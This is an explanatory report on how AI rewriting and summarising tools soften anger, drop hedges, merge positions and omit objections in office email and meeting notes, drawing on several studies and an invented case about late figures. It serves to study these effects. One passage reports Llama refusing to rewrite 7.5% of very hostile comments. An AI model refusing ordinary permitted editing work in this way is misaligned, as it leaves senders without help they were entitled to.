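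Office emails usually express less sentiment than tweets, so even modest softening could remove the few signs of irritation in a note like Dana's.

### Opinions in professional writing

To check whether people are more careful when their reputation is at stake, Abdulhai and colleagues looked at peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The rules forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see who wrote each review. Detection software still classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated.

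The researchers compared one fully human review with one fully AI-generated review for each of about 9,000 papers. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, a difference of 0.3, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. The criteria differed more than the scores. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to mention clarity as a weakness, while AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results.

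Each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, though differences between reviewers might. A reviewer who breaks the rules to save time may not have read the paper closely enough to notice that it was unclear. These reviews also came almost entirely from a model, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a careful reviewer asks for help with wording. The nearest office equivalent is probably a manager who has a chatbot write the annual appraisals. If the result holds there, employees would receive slightly kinder ratings, for reasons their manager might not have chosen.

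### Whose writing changes most

If tools pull everyone towards one style, the people whose writing usually differs most from it will lose the most of their own style. HR Simulator's emails and the contractions in van Nuenen's stories both fit this prediction. It would apply to Dana and to anyone else whose emails colleagues could recognise without seeing a name. It may also apply to whole groups of writers, though the evidence for that is weaker.

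*Exploring How AI-Suggested Politeness Strategies Influence Email Writing and Social Perception* (2025), a University of Waterloo study, describes an online experiment in which 52 people wrote emails with AI suggestions that used different kinds of politeness. The writers tended to copy the kind of politeness they saw. Non-native English speakers did so more than native speakers, partly because they relied more on AI tools in general.

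More deferential suggestions, which treat the recipient as someone to be careful with, also made writers see the relationship as more distant. So if Markus writes to Dana in English and the tool keeps offering "I would be most grateful if you could", he may begin to feel that they are on formal terms. Comparing his draft with the final email wouldn't reveal this, because the tool would have influenced what he meant to convey before he wrote the draft. The experiment had only 52 participants, so it provides little evidence of how large or lasting the effect would be between colleagues who have known each other for years.

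Abdulhai and colleagues cite Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), who found that AI suggestions make the writing of people outside the West more Western in style. The trial by Abdulhai and colleagues can't add evidence on this because all its participants were native English speakers living in the United States. A company with offices in several countries should be cautious about applying the trial's results to all of its staff.

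Women may also get different results from these tools, according to *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026). The Johns Hopkins researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version contained features that earlier research had found more common in women's language, such as hedges, "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was worded more directly. The researchers then gave both versions to four models.

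Requests with features more common among women generally produced plainer, less formal documents with shorter words. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications. Adding a man's or woman's name to the request made no consistent difference. The complexity of a request explained at most about a third of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less, so the models weren't simply copying the style of the request.

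The researchers found no significant difference in politeness, or in a word-based measure of confidence and authority, so it is harder to conclude that the tools made women sound weak. Plain language isn't necessarily a disadvantage in an email. In Dunham (2026), *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, Van Koevering says that an AI judge usually picked the documents from the more direct requests as more authoritative and competent. But an AI judge may have the same bias towards formal prose as the models.

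The experiment also differs from ordinary rewriting because it varied the wording of the request, while most of Dana's tone is in the draft she pastes in. The features were also rare in real requests, with hedges appearing in about 5% of full-sentence requests in one collection and 2% in another. In an example from the paper, the reply to the more collaborative request opens with "I'd be happy to help you" before the email begins. If the researchers measured whole replies, some of the informality may have come from the model's remarks to the user rather than from the email.

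The models were GPT-4 and three smaller ones, all old by now, so the size of the effect may well have changed. The more lasting lesson is that two employees can give the same tool the same task and get emails in different registers because one of them wrote "maybe we could". They wouldn't know, because neither would normally see the other's result.

### Why the changes go in one direction

Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that these changes come from the way developers train the models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually ask people to compare its answers and then train it to produce the kind those people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This rewards text that appeals to many people but doesn't reward preserving what a particular sender meant, because the people comparing answers usually don't know what that was. According to *Beyond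 the “Feeling” of AI*, a set of slides about AI and student writing, such training exaggerates stylistic habits that models already have.

This explanation is plausible, since competing companies all use some version of the method and their models drift in the same direction. But the evidence is circumstantial, because the companies also train their models on much of the same text, which contains a lot of edited prose and relatively few private emails between irritated colleagues. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give the same drafts to one model before and after preference training and compare the edits.

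The way the tools work probably contributes too. A person correcting a draft leaves most of the words alone unless there is a reason to change them. A chatbot usually generates the whole text again, so any phrase could change, even one nobody had objected to. This would help explain why asking for minimal edits achieves so little. Software that proposed individual corrections for the sender to accept or reject should do less damage, at least to the parts it left alone.

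Missing information must be part of the problem too. The tool has no information about the two earlier occasions when Markus was late, or about whether he and Dana normally joke with each other. Without that context, a formal and friendly tone is a sensible guess because it is unlikely to cause serious offence, and a new human assistant would probably choose it too.

Some styles are also difficult for models to produce. Nguyen and colleagues asked a version of Qwen 3 to rewrite emails so that they scored as low as possible on both empathy and formality. It failed until they showed it examples of blunt emails written by people. Even then, it assigned much lower probability to the words in the human emails than to those in its own. The examples still helped, which suggests that the tool may do better if Dana gives it a few of her old emails instead of a general request to keep her voice.

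The 32% reduction in van Nuenen's experiment shows that the wording of the request makes some difference. But he also found large differences between models. Given the ordinary request to improve the stories, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed them more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did. An employer may therefore influence its staff's tone more by choosing which tool to buy than the staff can by prompting carefully.

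### When the sender wants a different tone

Many people use these tools because they don't trust their first draft. Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* (2025) quotes several women who use AI to manage how they come across at work. One of them, Angela Tran, an account executive at a public relations firm, runs her emails through AI because she doesn't want to seem too pushy, so a gentler email is the result she wants.

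Another, Susannah Shattuck, head of product at Credo AI, asks Claude to revise her counteroffers to suppliers and finds that it almost always pushes her to negotiate harder. That is only one person's experience, but it differs from the general pattern. Asking for help with a negotiation gives the model a goal that a gentler email wouldn't serve. Dana asked only for something "more professional". She might have got a firmer email if she had explained that this was her third request and that she wanted Markus to take it seriously.

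People also accept softer wording when they can compare it with their own. In October 2022, 1,574 people took part in online political conversations in which an AI assistant suggested more polite or understanding ways to phrase their messages. They could send their original words instead, but they accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions, according to *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. People have more reason to moderate their language in a political argument than in a message about a late spreadsheet, so the rate could be lower at work.

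Their choice is better evidence than the heavy users' satisfaction in the essay trial, because it concerned one short message at a time. A single rephrased sentence is also easier to judge than a whole email that has changed throughout. Dana might delete "Thanks so much!" but miss the softened request just before it.

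## How much of the sender's attitude can a reader recover from polished text?

If a tool makes all of Dana's emails sound pleasant, Markus may learn to ignore the good wishes and look for other signs that she is annoyed. But if the tool turns her angry emails and her calm ones into much the same text, practice won't help him tell them apart.

Chen and Chen built a set of tests called MEZZO to tell these two situations apart. They model polishing, or rewriting a finished draft to make it read better, as a channel that may distort the sender's attitude. An angry sender writes a message, the tool rewrites it, and a reader estimates from the rewritten version how angry the sender was. MEZZO measures how closely that estimate still tracks the sender's actual level of anger.

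### How the test works

The researchers used existing collections of English text labelled for six social signals: emotion intensity, politeness, toxicity, irony, empathy and distress. As controls, they used labels for topic and sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), since polishing shouldn't affect these much. There were 33,841 messages, most no longer than 80 words.

Four small models that anyone can download rewrote the messages: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The number before the "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The standard request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." For comparison, the researchers also back-translated the same messages, as described earlier.

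The main reader was RoBERTa-large, an older language model that the researchers trained separately for each signal, using human-written messages and their labels. It then read new messages before and after polishing. Retention is the share of its accuracy that survives:

retention = corr(reading of polished message, label) / corr(reading of original message, label)

For most signals, "corr" is the rank correlation, which checks whether the reader puts the messages in the right order.

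The loss was largest for toxicity. The toxicity labels come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments on news articles. Each label is the fraction of up to ten people who found the comment toxic, as *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) explains. The correlation between the reader's estimates and these labels fell from 0.830 on the original comments to 0.345 after Llama polished them, a retention of 42%.

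Two of the comments had labels of 0.17 and 0.89, meaning that 17% of people found the first toxic and 89% found the second toxic. The reader estimated 0.33 and 0.93 from the originals, but 0.04 and 0.01 from Llama's versions, so the hostile comment now seemed slightly milder than the other. Llama had changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to a remark that another incident was only a matter of time, which kept the prediction but removed the contempt.

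Llama preserved the other signals better, retaining 67% for politeness, 86% for distress, 93% for emotion intensity and at least 95% for the rest. Qwen3-14B retained 94% to 105% of each of the six signals. (A figure above 100% means that the reader ranked the polished messages slightly better than it ranked the originals, which may be chance.) Size alone can't explain the difference between the two models, because Qwen3-8B is about the same size as Llama and still retained 90% of the toxicity signal.

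### Where on the scale the loss falls

Retention depends mainly on order, so it would not show a change like the one in Dana's five emails, whose range shrank while their order stayed the same.

Chen and Chen therefore also draw a compression curve. They sort the messages into ten groups by label and calculate the reader's average estimate for each group before polishing (*g*) and after it (*h*). Then they fit two straight lines that meet where *g* equals τ:

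*h* ≈ *a* + β₋ · min(*g* − τ, 0) + β₊ · max(*g* − τ, 0)

Here *a* is the height at which the lines meet, β₋ is the slope below that point and β₊ is the slope above it. A slope of 1 means the tool preserves the differences between messages, and a slope of 0 means it erases them. Sound engineers describe a compressor, a device that turns down loud passages, in much the same way.

For toxicity under Llama, the slope was 0.59 among the milder comments, meaning that two comments the reader originally placed a point apart ended up 0.59 apart on average. Among the more hostile comments, the slope was only 0.06. The pattern was similar but weaker for politeness, with a slope of 0.88 on the polite side and 0.42 on the rude side.

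When Llama polished the comments, it removed 95% of the variation in toxicity scores that followed the labels and only 11% of the rest. The polished comments still received different scores, but these had little to do with how hostile the originals had been. The overall range of scores shrank by only 39%, which understates how much information about hostility was lost.

Polishing raised the reader's ratings of distress and empathy at every level. Distress ratings rose by 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest fifth of messages and by 0.27 for the most distressed fifth. The increase is consistent with the extra emotional vocabulary that Abdulhai and colleagues found in edited essays. Because the calmest messages rose more, the gap between the two groups narrowed, so a tool can make everyone sound more upset and also make it harder to tell who is upset.

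The sentiment control was preserved almost perfectly, although the Warwick researchers found that AI paraphrases soften the sentiment of tweets. The two results are compatible because the control has only three categories, so a furious tweet that becomes mildly critical still counts as negative.

### Can a reader learn to compensate?

Chen and Chen call a loss a shift if a reader can learn to undo it, and a collapse if different sender states now produce the same text, so that no reader can tell them apart. Earlier work couldn't separate the two. For example, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) showed that AI rewriting changes what classifiers infer about an author's personality, age or gender, but it used classifiers trained only on original text, so it couldn't show whether a reader could learn to undo the change.

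MEZZO avoids this problem by retraining the reader on polished messages paired with the original messages' labels. For toxicity under Llama, this raised the correlation from 0.345 to 0.533, closing 39% of the original 0.485 gap (0.830 − 0.345). MEZZO counts that 39% as shift and the remaining 61% as collapse. For politeness, retraining closed 54% of a smaller gap.

Warning the reader helped much less. When the researchers told an LLM judge, Qwen3-14B, that an AI had polished each message and asked it to judge what the original writer had felt, its toxicity gap shrank by only 6%. A label such as "edited with AI" might therefore be of little use to Markus, because he would know that something could be missing but not what.

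The word "collapse" is stronger than the test can support, though, because the test shows only what one model learned from at most 4,000 messages in a single training run. On irony, the retrained reader scored 0.852 on Llama's versions, while the original reader scored 0.805 on the untouched tweets. Polishing can't have added information about whether a writer was being ironic, so the original reader must have missed some clues. A better reader might also recover more of the lost hostility, although it is hard to see how anyone could recover "drunk moron" from a bland sentence about another incident.

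### What the tool deletes

Llama removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it, swearing from 82%, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifiers from 65%. Qwen3-14B removed much less, cutting swearing from 26% and exclamation marks from 8%. Swearing alone has a rank correlation of 0.46 with the toxicity labels, so deleting it removes a good deal of the evidence of the sender's attitude. Style guides treat all of these forms as excess, and a tool that follows their advice will cut three exclamation marks whether the sender was careless or furious.

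The loss also grows with the amount of rewriting. The researchers compared fourteen conditions, which covered different models, different requests and back-translation. For each additional tenth of a message's tokens (words or pieces of words) that changed, toxicity retention fell by 9.7 percentage points and politeness retention by 7.8. Retention fell by 2.5 points for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress, and less than one each for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic.

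These figures are averages, and individual tools vary. Back-translation changed 21% of the tokens and kept 92% of the toxicity signal, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 25% and kept only 76%. How much of the signal a tool keeps evidently depends on which words it changes as well as how many.

Llama also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the toxicity comments, almost all of them very hostile. The 42% figure excludes these. If the reader receives the refusal instead of a message, retention falls to 31%. Chen and Chen describe these senders as "silenced", but that seems too strong for email, where senders can still send the original if the tool refuses to rewrite it.

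### Who goes unnoticed

Chen and Chen simulated ranking a company's incoming messages by hostility, so that the worst could be dealt with first. Half of the senders, chosen at random, polished their messages with Llama. Among senders who were truly in the most hostile tenth, the ranking found 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished.

Someone checking the quality of the whole ranking might miss the problem. A score for how well the top of the list matches the true order, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.89 when nobody polished their comments to 0.85 when half did. Other fairly hostile comments, written without help, presumably replaced the missing ones, so the top of the list still looked reasonable. The score fell to 0.68 when everyone polished.

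Real senders don't decide at random whether to polish a message. If angry senders are especially likely to ask for help with wording, more of them would disappear from the ranking than in the simulation. If they tend to press send before they think of asking for help, fewer would.

### Asking the tool to keep the tone

The researchers also tried three other requests. In one, they asked the model only to correct grammar, spelling and punctuation. In another, they asked for a more professional message. In the third, they told the model to keep the writer's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity", including how angry or polite the message sounded.

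| Request | Qwen3-14B: tokens changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained | Llama-3.1-8B: tokens changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Keep the tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| More professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 63% | 28% | 42% |

Qwen3-14B kept the tone by leaving nearly all of the draft unchanged. It changed even less than when it was only correcting grammar, so the sender gets hardly any polish. Llama rewrote as much as before and made the typical message 35% longer, but it preserved more of the hostility and rudeness.

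The grammar-only request worked well with both models. It worked better than it did with the student essays, perhaps because these messages were short and had no expert comments for the model to act on.

Dana's request for something "more professional" caused the greatest loss, with even Qwen3-14B losing 40% of the toxicity signal. Llama's 88% retention for irony (not in the table) overstates how much was retained, because pure guessing scores 0.5 on the irony measure. The reader lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

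People can now make a message sound professional with a click. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve and summarise content on Mac* lists "Professional" among the tones a user can choose, and Google's *GenAI Rewriting API* offers app developers the same option. In one of Google's examples, "Hey, need that thing ASAP" becomes "Could you please provide the requested document at your earliest convenience?" The rewrite removes the sender's urgency and lets the recipient send the document when it suits him.

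Larger commercial models don't necessarily follow tone-preserving requests as closely as Qwen3-14B did. When van Nuenen asked the models to keep the author's voice, the average change in style fell by 38% for GPT-5.4, 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected in places, slightly increasing contractions, which they had previously cut. Causal words such as "because" still became rarer. He measured style, not how much of the sender's attitude a reader could infer from it. Even so, his results make it unsafe to assume that a bigger model will preserve the tone when asked.

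### How far the results apply to office email

Most of MEZZO's messages are tweets, news comments or reactions to news stories. The politeness collection is closer to workplace messages because it contains requests between online volunteers. Bluntness among these volunteers can also reflect rank. *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013) found that polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to win election to a higher status and became less polite once they had it.

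Dana's note contains no swearing, exclamation marks or capitals for emphasis, so the toxicity results are little help in predicting whether a tool would preserve her irritation. The politeness results are a better guide to her case, but for the professional request they vary widely, from 81% with Qwen3-14B to 42% with Llama, and the reader wasn't very good at judging politeness in the first place.

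Only software readers were tested on the polished messages, and they were given each one in isolation. Markus knows that he has missed two earlier deadlines, so he might guess from the facts alone that Dana is annoyed. But he would also be reading quickly, with no training in recognising polished anger. A human reader might therefore recover more or less of the sender's attitude than the software did, and only an experiment with human readers could settle which.

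Another difficulty is that MEZZO's toxicity and politeness labels record what readers perceive, which can be a poor guide to what the writer feels. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes the emotion a writer feels from the emotion she expresses and the emotion readers perceive. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users which emotions their own posts expressed, then asked other people to judge the same posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

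The empathy and distress labels are better in this respect because the writers supplied them. Buechel, Buffone and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*, had 403 people read news articles, rate their own feelings and then describe them as they would to friends. Llama retained 95% of the empathy signal and 86% of the distress signal. These results come closest to a sender's real state, and the losses are fairly small. But this part of the test used only 372 messages, and people have much less reason to tone down sympathy for strangers in the news than anger at a colleague.

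The largest losses also come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that is old by current standards, so it would be a mistake to apply its 42% to every writing assistant. Some writing tools do still use small models. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, ML Kit's rewriting feature runs entirely on the user's device, using a compact model called Gemini Nano. MEZZO didn't test that model, and the results for Llama and the Qwen models differ too much to predict how it would perform.

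### Is it bad to lose the hostility?

Many senders would consider an AI writing tool a failure if recipients could still detect their anger. In interviews reported in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025), a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States said that AI writes his emails so that he doesn't reply with "the emotional outrage I might have". In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria describe using AI to make messages to clients "safe to send".

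Recipients may want protection too. SoftBank (2026) sells a system called SoftVoice that makes angry callers sound calmer to call-centre staff, and the company reports that it reduced perceived anger by more than 30% in tests. SoftVoice does not change the words, so the operator still hears the full complaint. A rewriting tool does change them, and Markus has nothing else from which to judge the sender's attitude.

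Wording can also reveal things that a reader shouldn't act on. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had AI models rewrite American consumers' complaints in styles associated with different ages, levels of education and social classes. The systems that decided the complaints gave slightly more generous remedies to the older, more educated and higher-class styles. Rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style beforehand cut one model's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, and the facts affected its decisions about as much as before. However, the original gaps in monetary awards were under half a percentage point, and the rewriting reversed two of the gaps in another system. These findings are a reason to be careful about judging people by their prose, but they are weak support for standardising everyone's email.

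Managers have reasons to want some of the anger left in. *Positive, Proactive, and Committed* (Stickney and Geddes, 2014) found that employees highly committed to their organisation express anger to management or to the people responsible for the problem. Dana's irritation could therefore mean that she cares about the accounts, and a manager who never sees it may learn about the regional offices too late. An earlier exploratory survey, *An Empirical Examination of the Dual Threshold Model of Anger Expression* (Stickney and Geddes, 2005), linked expressed anger to good outcomes at work and silence to bad ones. It also found some evidence that excessive anger harms the person who shows it. The survey relied on people's accounts of particular incidents, so it can't establish that expressing the anger caused the better outcomes.

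The case for preserving urgency is stronger, because a delay can do harm whatever the sender feels. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings* summarises an argument by Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys that polite wording takes more effort to interpret and leaves people less sure what the speaker means. This could be disastrous for pilots in an emergency, though in most offices it only wastes money.

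But a message can be polite without being vague. *Say it as it is* (2019) reports an experiment and two field studies of how managers respond to employees' suggestions. Managers endorsed direct suggestions more often when the employee was credible, in the American studies, or polite, in the Chinese one. A rewriting tool could give Dana this combination:

> Hi Markus, please send me the March figures by noon on Thursday. This is the third time they have been late, and I can't close the books without them. I think the problem may be the handover from the regional offices, but I need you to sort it out.

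This version removes most of the hostility and keeps the urgency. Chen and Chen doubt that a tool can reliably separate the two without knowing more about the sender than is in the draft. They may well be right, but Dana can supply some of the missing information by telling the tool what Markus has to understand. Whether the tool should also preserve anger she would rather hide depends on what it means to be faithful to her intent.

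## What do AI summaries and meeting notes do to tone and position?

A summarising tool has to leave out most of the original, unlike a rewriting tool, which can keep everything Dana wrote and still change how she sounds. The people whose words are summarised rarely get to tell the tool what mattered to them.

Suppose, in an invented example, that Dana brings up the late figures on a video call. She says that this is the third month running, that she is tired of chasing people, and that the handover from the regional offices may be the problem. Markus replies that, as far as he knows, the offices never send him anything before the tenth. Priya, who runs the finance department, proposes giving them an earlier deadline. Tom, who manages the offices, says that two of the smaller ones are already struggling and might not cope. Nobody answers him. Markus says, "I suppose we could try it," Priya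 says, "Great, let's move on," and a few minutes later an AI note-taker sends everyone this:

> The team discussed the late March figures, which result from the handover from the regional offices. The offices do not submit their data before the tenth of the month. Participants raised concerns about the regional offices. The team agreed to an earlier deadline. Action: Markus to inform the offices.

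The summary keeps the subject, the decision and the action, which is what most people want from meeting notes. It leaves out Dana's weariness, the silence after Tom spoke, and the fact that this was the third month running. A colleague who missed the call would imagine a calm discussion about scheduling, even though the omissions don't make any sentence false.

Dana said that the handover "may be" the problem, but the summary drops her hedge. This saves very little space, and Tom will read that the meeting blamed his offices. The summary also states Markus's excuse as fact, although he offered it only as his belief and had an obvious interest in believing it.

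The summary "Participants raised concerns about the regional offices" is literally true, but it merges Dana's concern with Tom's and so puts the two on the same side. Dana worried that the offices were holding her up, while Tom worried that they had too much to do.

"The team agreed" covers a proposal from Priya, a reluctant yes from Markus and an objection from Tom that nobody discussed. Tom now has to correct the notes in front of everyone or appear to have accepted the deadline. A human minute-taker might have written the same thing, and many offices do treat silence as agreement. Roi Carmel, who runs a company that sells meeting software, gives a similar example in Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?* A summary may record "team aligned on next steps" and omit the person who disagreed but chose not to argue.

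### How often summaries change sentiment and framing

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compares four language models' summaries of 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics with the originals. GPT-4o-mini classified each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. For the reviews, the summary's label differed from the original's in 14.5% to 16% of cases with three of the models, and in 34.5% with the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, which are closer to meetings, the labels differed in 21.9% to 26.2% of cases, depending on the model.

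Almost all of the changes in the interviews were to or from neutral, and fewer than 1% went from positive to negative or the reverse. A classifier that labels borderline texts inconsistently could produce some of these changes, but then changes to neutral should be about as common as changes from it. This was roughly true of Llama-3-8B, one of the four models, with 8.9% of the interviews going from negative to neutral and 8.0% from neutral to negative.

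The reviews are better evidence of a real change. With the same model, 6.7% went from positive to neutral and only 2.3% from neutral to positive. The model seems to have toned down praise, much as a model did when paraphrasing tweets in the Warwick study.

All four models are now old, and the study compared their summaries with the original texts, not with summaries written by people. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) made that comparison in *Frame In, Frame Out*, using one-sentence summaries of BBC news stories. They counted a summary as "framed" if it steered the reader towards one interpretation, for example by using evaluative wording or assigning responsibility. For one story, the human summary said a study had found that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. An AI system wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

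Both versions fit the facts. Condensing can add hostility as well as remove it, as it would if a note-taker headed its email about Dana's call "Finance and regional offices clash over late figures".

After correcting for errors in automated labelling, Pastorino and Moosavi found that large models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed stories more than people did when summarising them. People framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of those about health and science. The labels came from a vote by three OpenAI models on whether each of 15,499 summaries, from 27 systems, was framed. Experts labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had labelled unframed.

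The correction assumes that the voting models make the same mistakes about every system. That is doubtful because some of the smaller systems wrote poor summaries, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Systems given extra training on the BBC summaries framed less than their original versions, which is more useful for buyers of these tools to know. A supplier could probably reduce framing by training a note-taking tool on plain examples. The rates may not carry over to meeting notes, because news summaries also have to attract readers.

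### How doubt disappears

The best measurements of hedges lost in summaries come from medicine. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used software to mark 9,184 statements in 1,200 clinical documents with one of five levels of certainty. The levels included "probable", "possible" and a level for conditions that the doctors only meant to check. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarised each document for the next clinician.

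About half of the conditions appeared in the summaries. When one did, the model kept the original level of certainty 43% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 42% of cases, it removed the qualifying words and stated the condition as definite. It made a statement more doubtful only about 2% of the time.

These figures don't necessarily mean that the models turned two in five hedges into facts, because just over a third of the marked statements were firm denials, such as "no evidence of" a condition. The five levels also don't include one for a condition that is definitely present. If a record first mentions possible pneumonia and later confirms it, the software could still mark it as possible, and a summary that correctly said "pneumonia" would then count as an error.

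Even so, much of the loss was avoidable. When Du and colleagues told the models to preserve uncertain statements, the share that became definite fell to 24–29%, and the share that kept their level of certainty rose to 56–63%. The models could evidently recognise many of the hedges they had been dropping. Gemini chose the right level 78% of the time when asked how certain a statement was.

The same models also rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. These versions kept the level of certainty even less often, between 34% and 39% of the time without the extra instruction. Patients are less able than doctors to notice that a diagnosis has become too definite. The same problem might arise in an office when a technical discussion is summarised for people in another department, who wouldn't know that the engineers were still guessing.

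Hedges serve more purposes in an office than in a hospital record. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" is describing the evidence. When Dana says "I think you need to sort it out," she has no doubt, and "I think" only makes the demand more polite. A summary that drops it reports her position correctly but makes her sound blunter. Dropping "may be" from her remark about the handover is a more serious error, but a tool told to keep every hedge would treat the two cases alike.

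### When something a person said becomes a fact

Markus's excuse about the tenth of the month is an example of what *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) calls viewpoint distortion, where a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. The paper's annotators looked for this and nine other types of error in summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the summaries.

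The annotators found viewpoint distortion in 20.8% of the summaries. It tended to come near the beginning, often because users had explained why they were asking and the summary repeated the explanation as fact. Much of this is harmless. If someone tells an assistant that he has no time for a long television series, few readers will mind a summary that says he has no time. Ramnath and colleagues accept that such errors are subjective and matter mainly when the stakes are high, as in a conversation between a bank and a customer. The stakes would also be high in a meeting about who was at fault for something.

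The researchers then asked language models to find the errors. The table shows six of the ten error types, with invented examples from Dana's call. Each score is the average of a model's success rates on summaries with the error and on summaries without it, so guessing would score 50%.

| Type of error | What it might look like in the notes | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint distortion | "The offices do not submit their data before the tenth." | 78% | 57% |
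| Changed meaning | "Markus welcomed the proposal." | 55% | 52% |
| Missed turn | Tom's objection is absent. | 83% | 60% |
| Wrong order | "The team agreed to an earlier deadline. Tom then raised concerns." | 78% | 73% |
| Wrong speaker | "Tom said that the handover may be the problem." | 71% | 73% |
| Added explanation | "Dana was frustrated because of her workload." | 73% | 73% |

The other four types are details linked to the wrong thing, invented remarks, assumptions about a speaker's identity, and any missing detail at all.

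Changed meaning is probably the closest of these to a change of tone, since it includes exaggeration and questions that turn into statements. Both judges were little better than chance at detecting it. The annotators were fairly strict about what counted, so the judges may have applied a looser standard, and newer models may do better. For now, relying on a second model to catch wording like "Markus welcomed the proposal" would be unwise.

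These conversations were also easier to summarise than a meeting, because each had two clearly labelled participants who took turns typing. A meeting note-taker may have to follow eight people who interrupt each other, so the rates could well be higher for meetings. The rates reported here also come from one model and a small sample.

### Whose position gets into the summary

In Ramnath and colleagues' sample, 29.7% of the summaries missed at least one turn, usually one from the middle of the conversation. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found a similar pattern in debates among people competing for attention. The study used five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates, which contained 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006.

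The researchers first had to solve a measurement problem. In a toy debate, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste, and Ringo would prefer pastries. BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, gave a faithful summary 0.79. It gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions, but only 0.62 to an accurate paraphrase. A company that used such a score to choose a note-taking tool might therefore pick one that swaps people's positions over one that rewords them accurately.

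Cunningham and colleagues therefore asked another model to infer what each speaker had said from the summary alone, then compared the result with that person's speech. The faithful summary of the toy debate scored 0.77 and the swapped one 0.50. The accurate paraphrase scored only 0.56, so a low score can reflect new wording as well as a lost opinion.

In the real debates, the two Claude models represented early speakers more accurately than later ones. The much smaller Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle. Speaking order had the least effect on GPT-5. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order.

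The researchers got better results by changing the procedure. They had the models summarise each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then combine the results by theme before writing the final summary. This reduced the effect of speaking order for all five models. With GPT-5 and the Claude models, though, the earliest speakers were represented slightly less well than before, so some of the gain in fairness came from that decline.

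People usually object after a proposal and before a decision, so objections tend to come in the middle of a meeting, as Tom's did. If the pattern holds for meetings, notes will tend to leave out objections and make groups seem more united than they were. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from a series of prepared speeches, which is quite different from a call in which people respond to each other.

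The summaries also represented some speakers better than others. Speakers of languages with less text online fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, though those translations may have lost some of the meaning. Left-of-centre parties fared better, mainly because the summaries included more of what they said. Most office meetings don't divide along party lines, but the result shows that a summary can represent one speaker better than another without misquoting either.

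### When the notes name the wrong person

A tool has to work out who is speaking before it can summarise a meeting, and mistakes at this stage can credit people with opinions they don't hold. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorded meeting in which three people spoke in quick succession. One offered to explain something, another asked whether the code had good notes, and the first admitted that it was full of rubbish. Google's speech recognition merged these remarks, and the software attributed them all to the third person, who had said only "Yeah".

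If a tool did this to Dana's call, it could credit Priya's proposal to Markus, who would then seem to have suggested the plan he only reluctantly accepted. Summaries can also be wrong when the transcript is correct. A study by He and colleagues found that even strong models such as GPT-4o sometimes made subtle mistakes when summarising correct transcripts.

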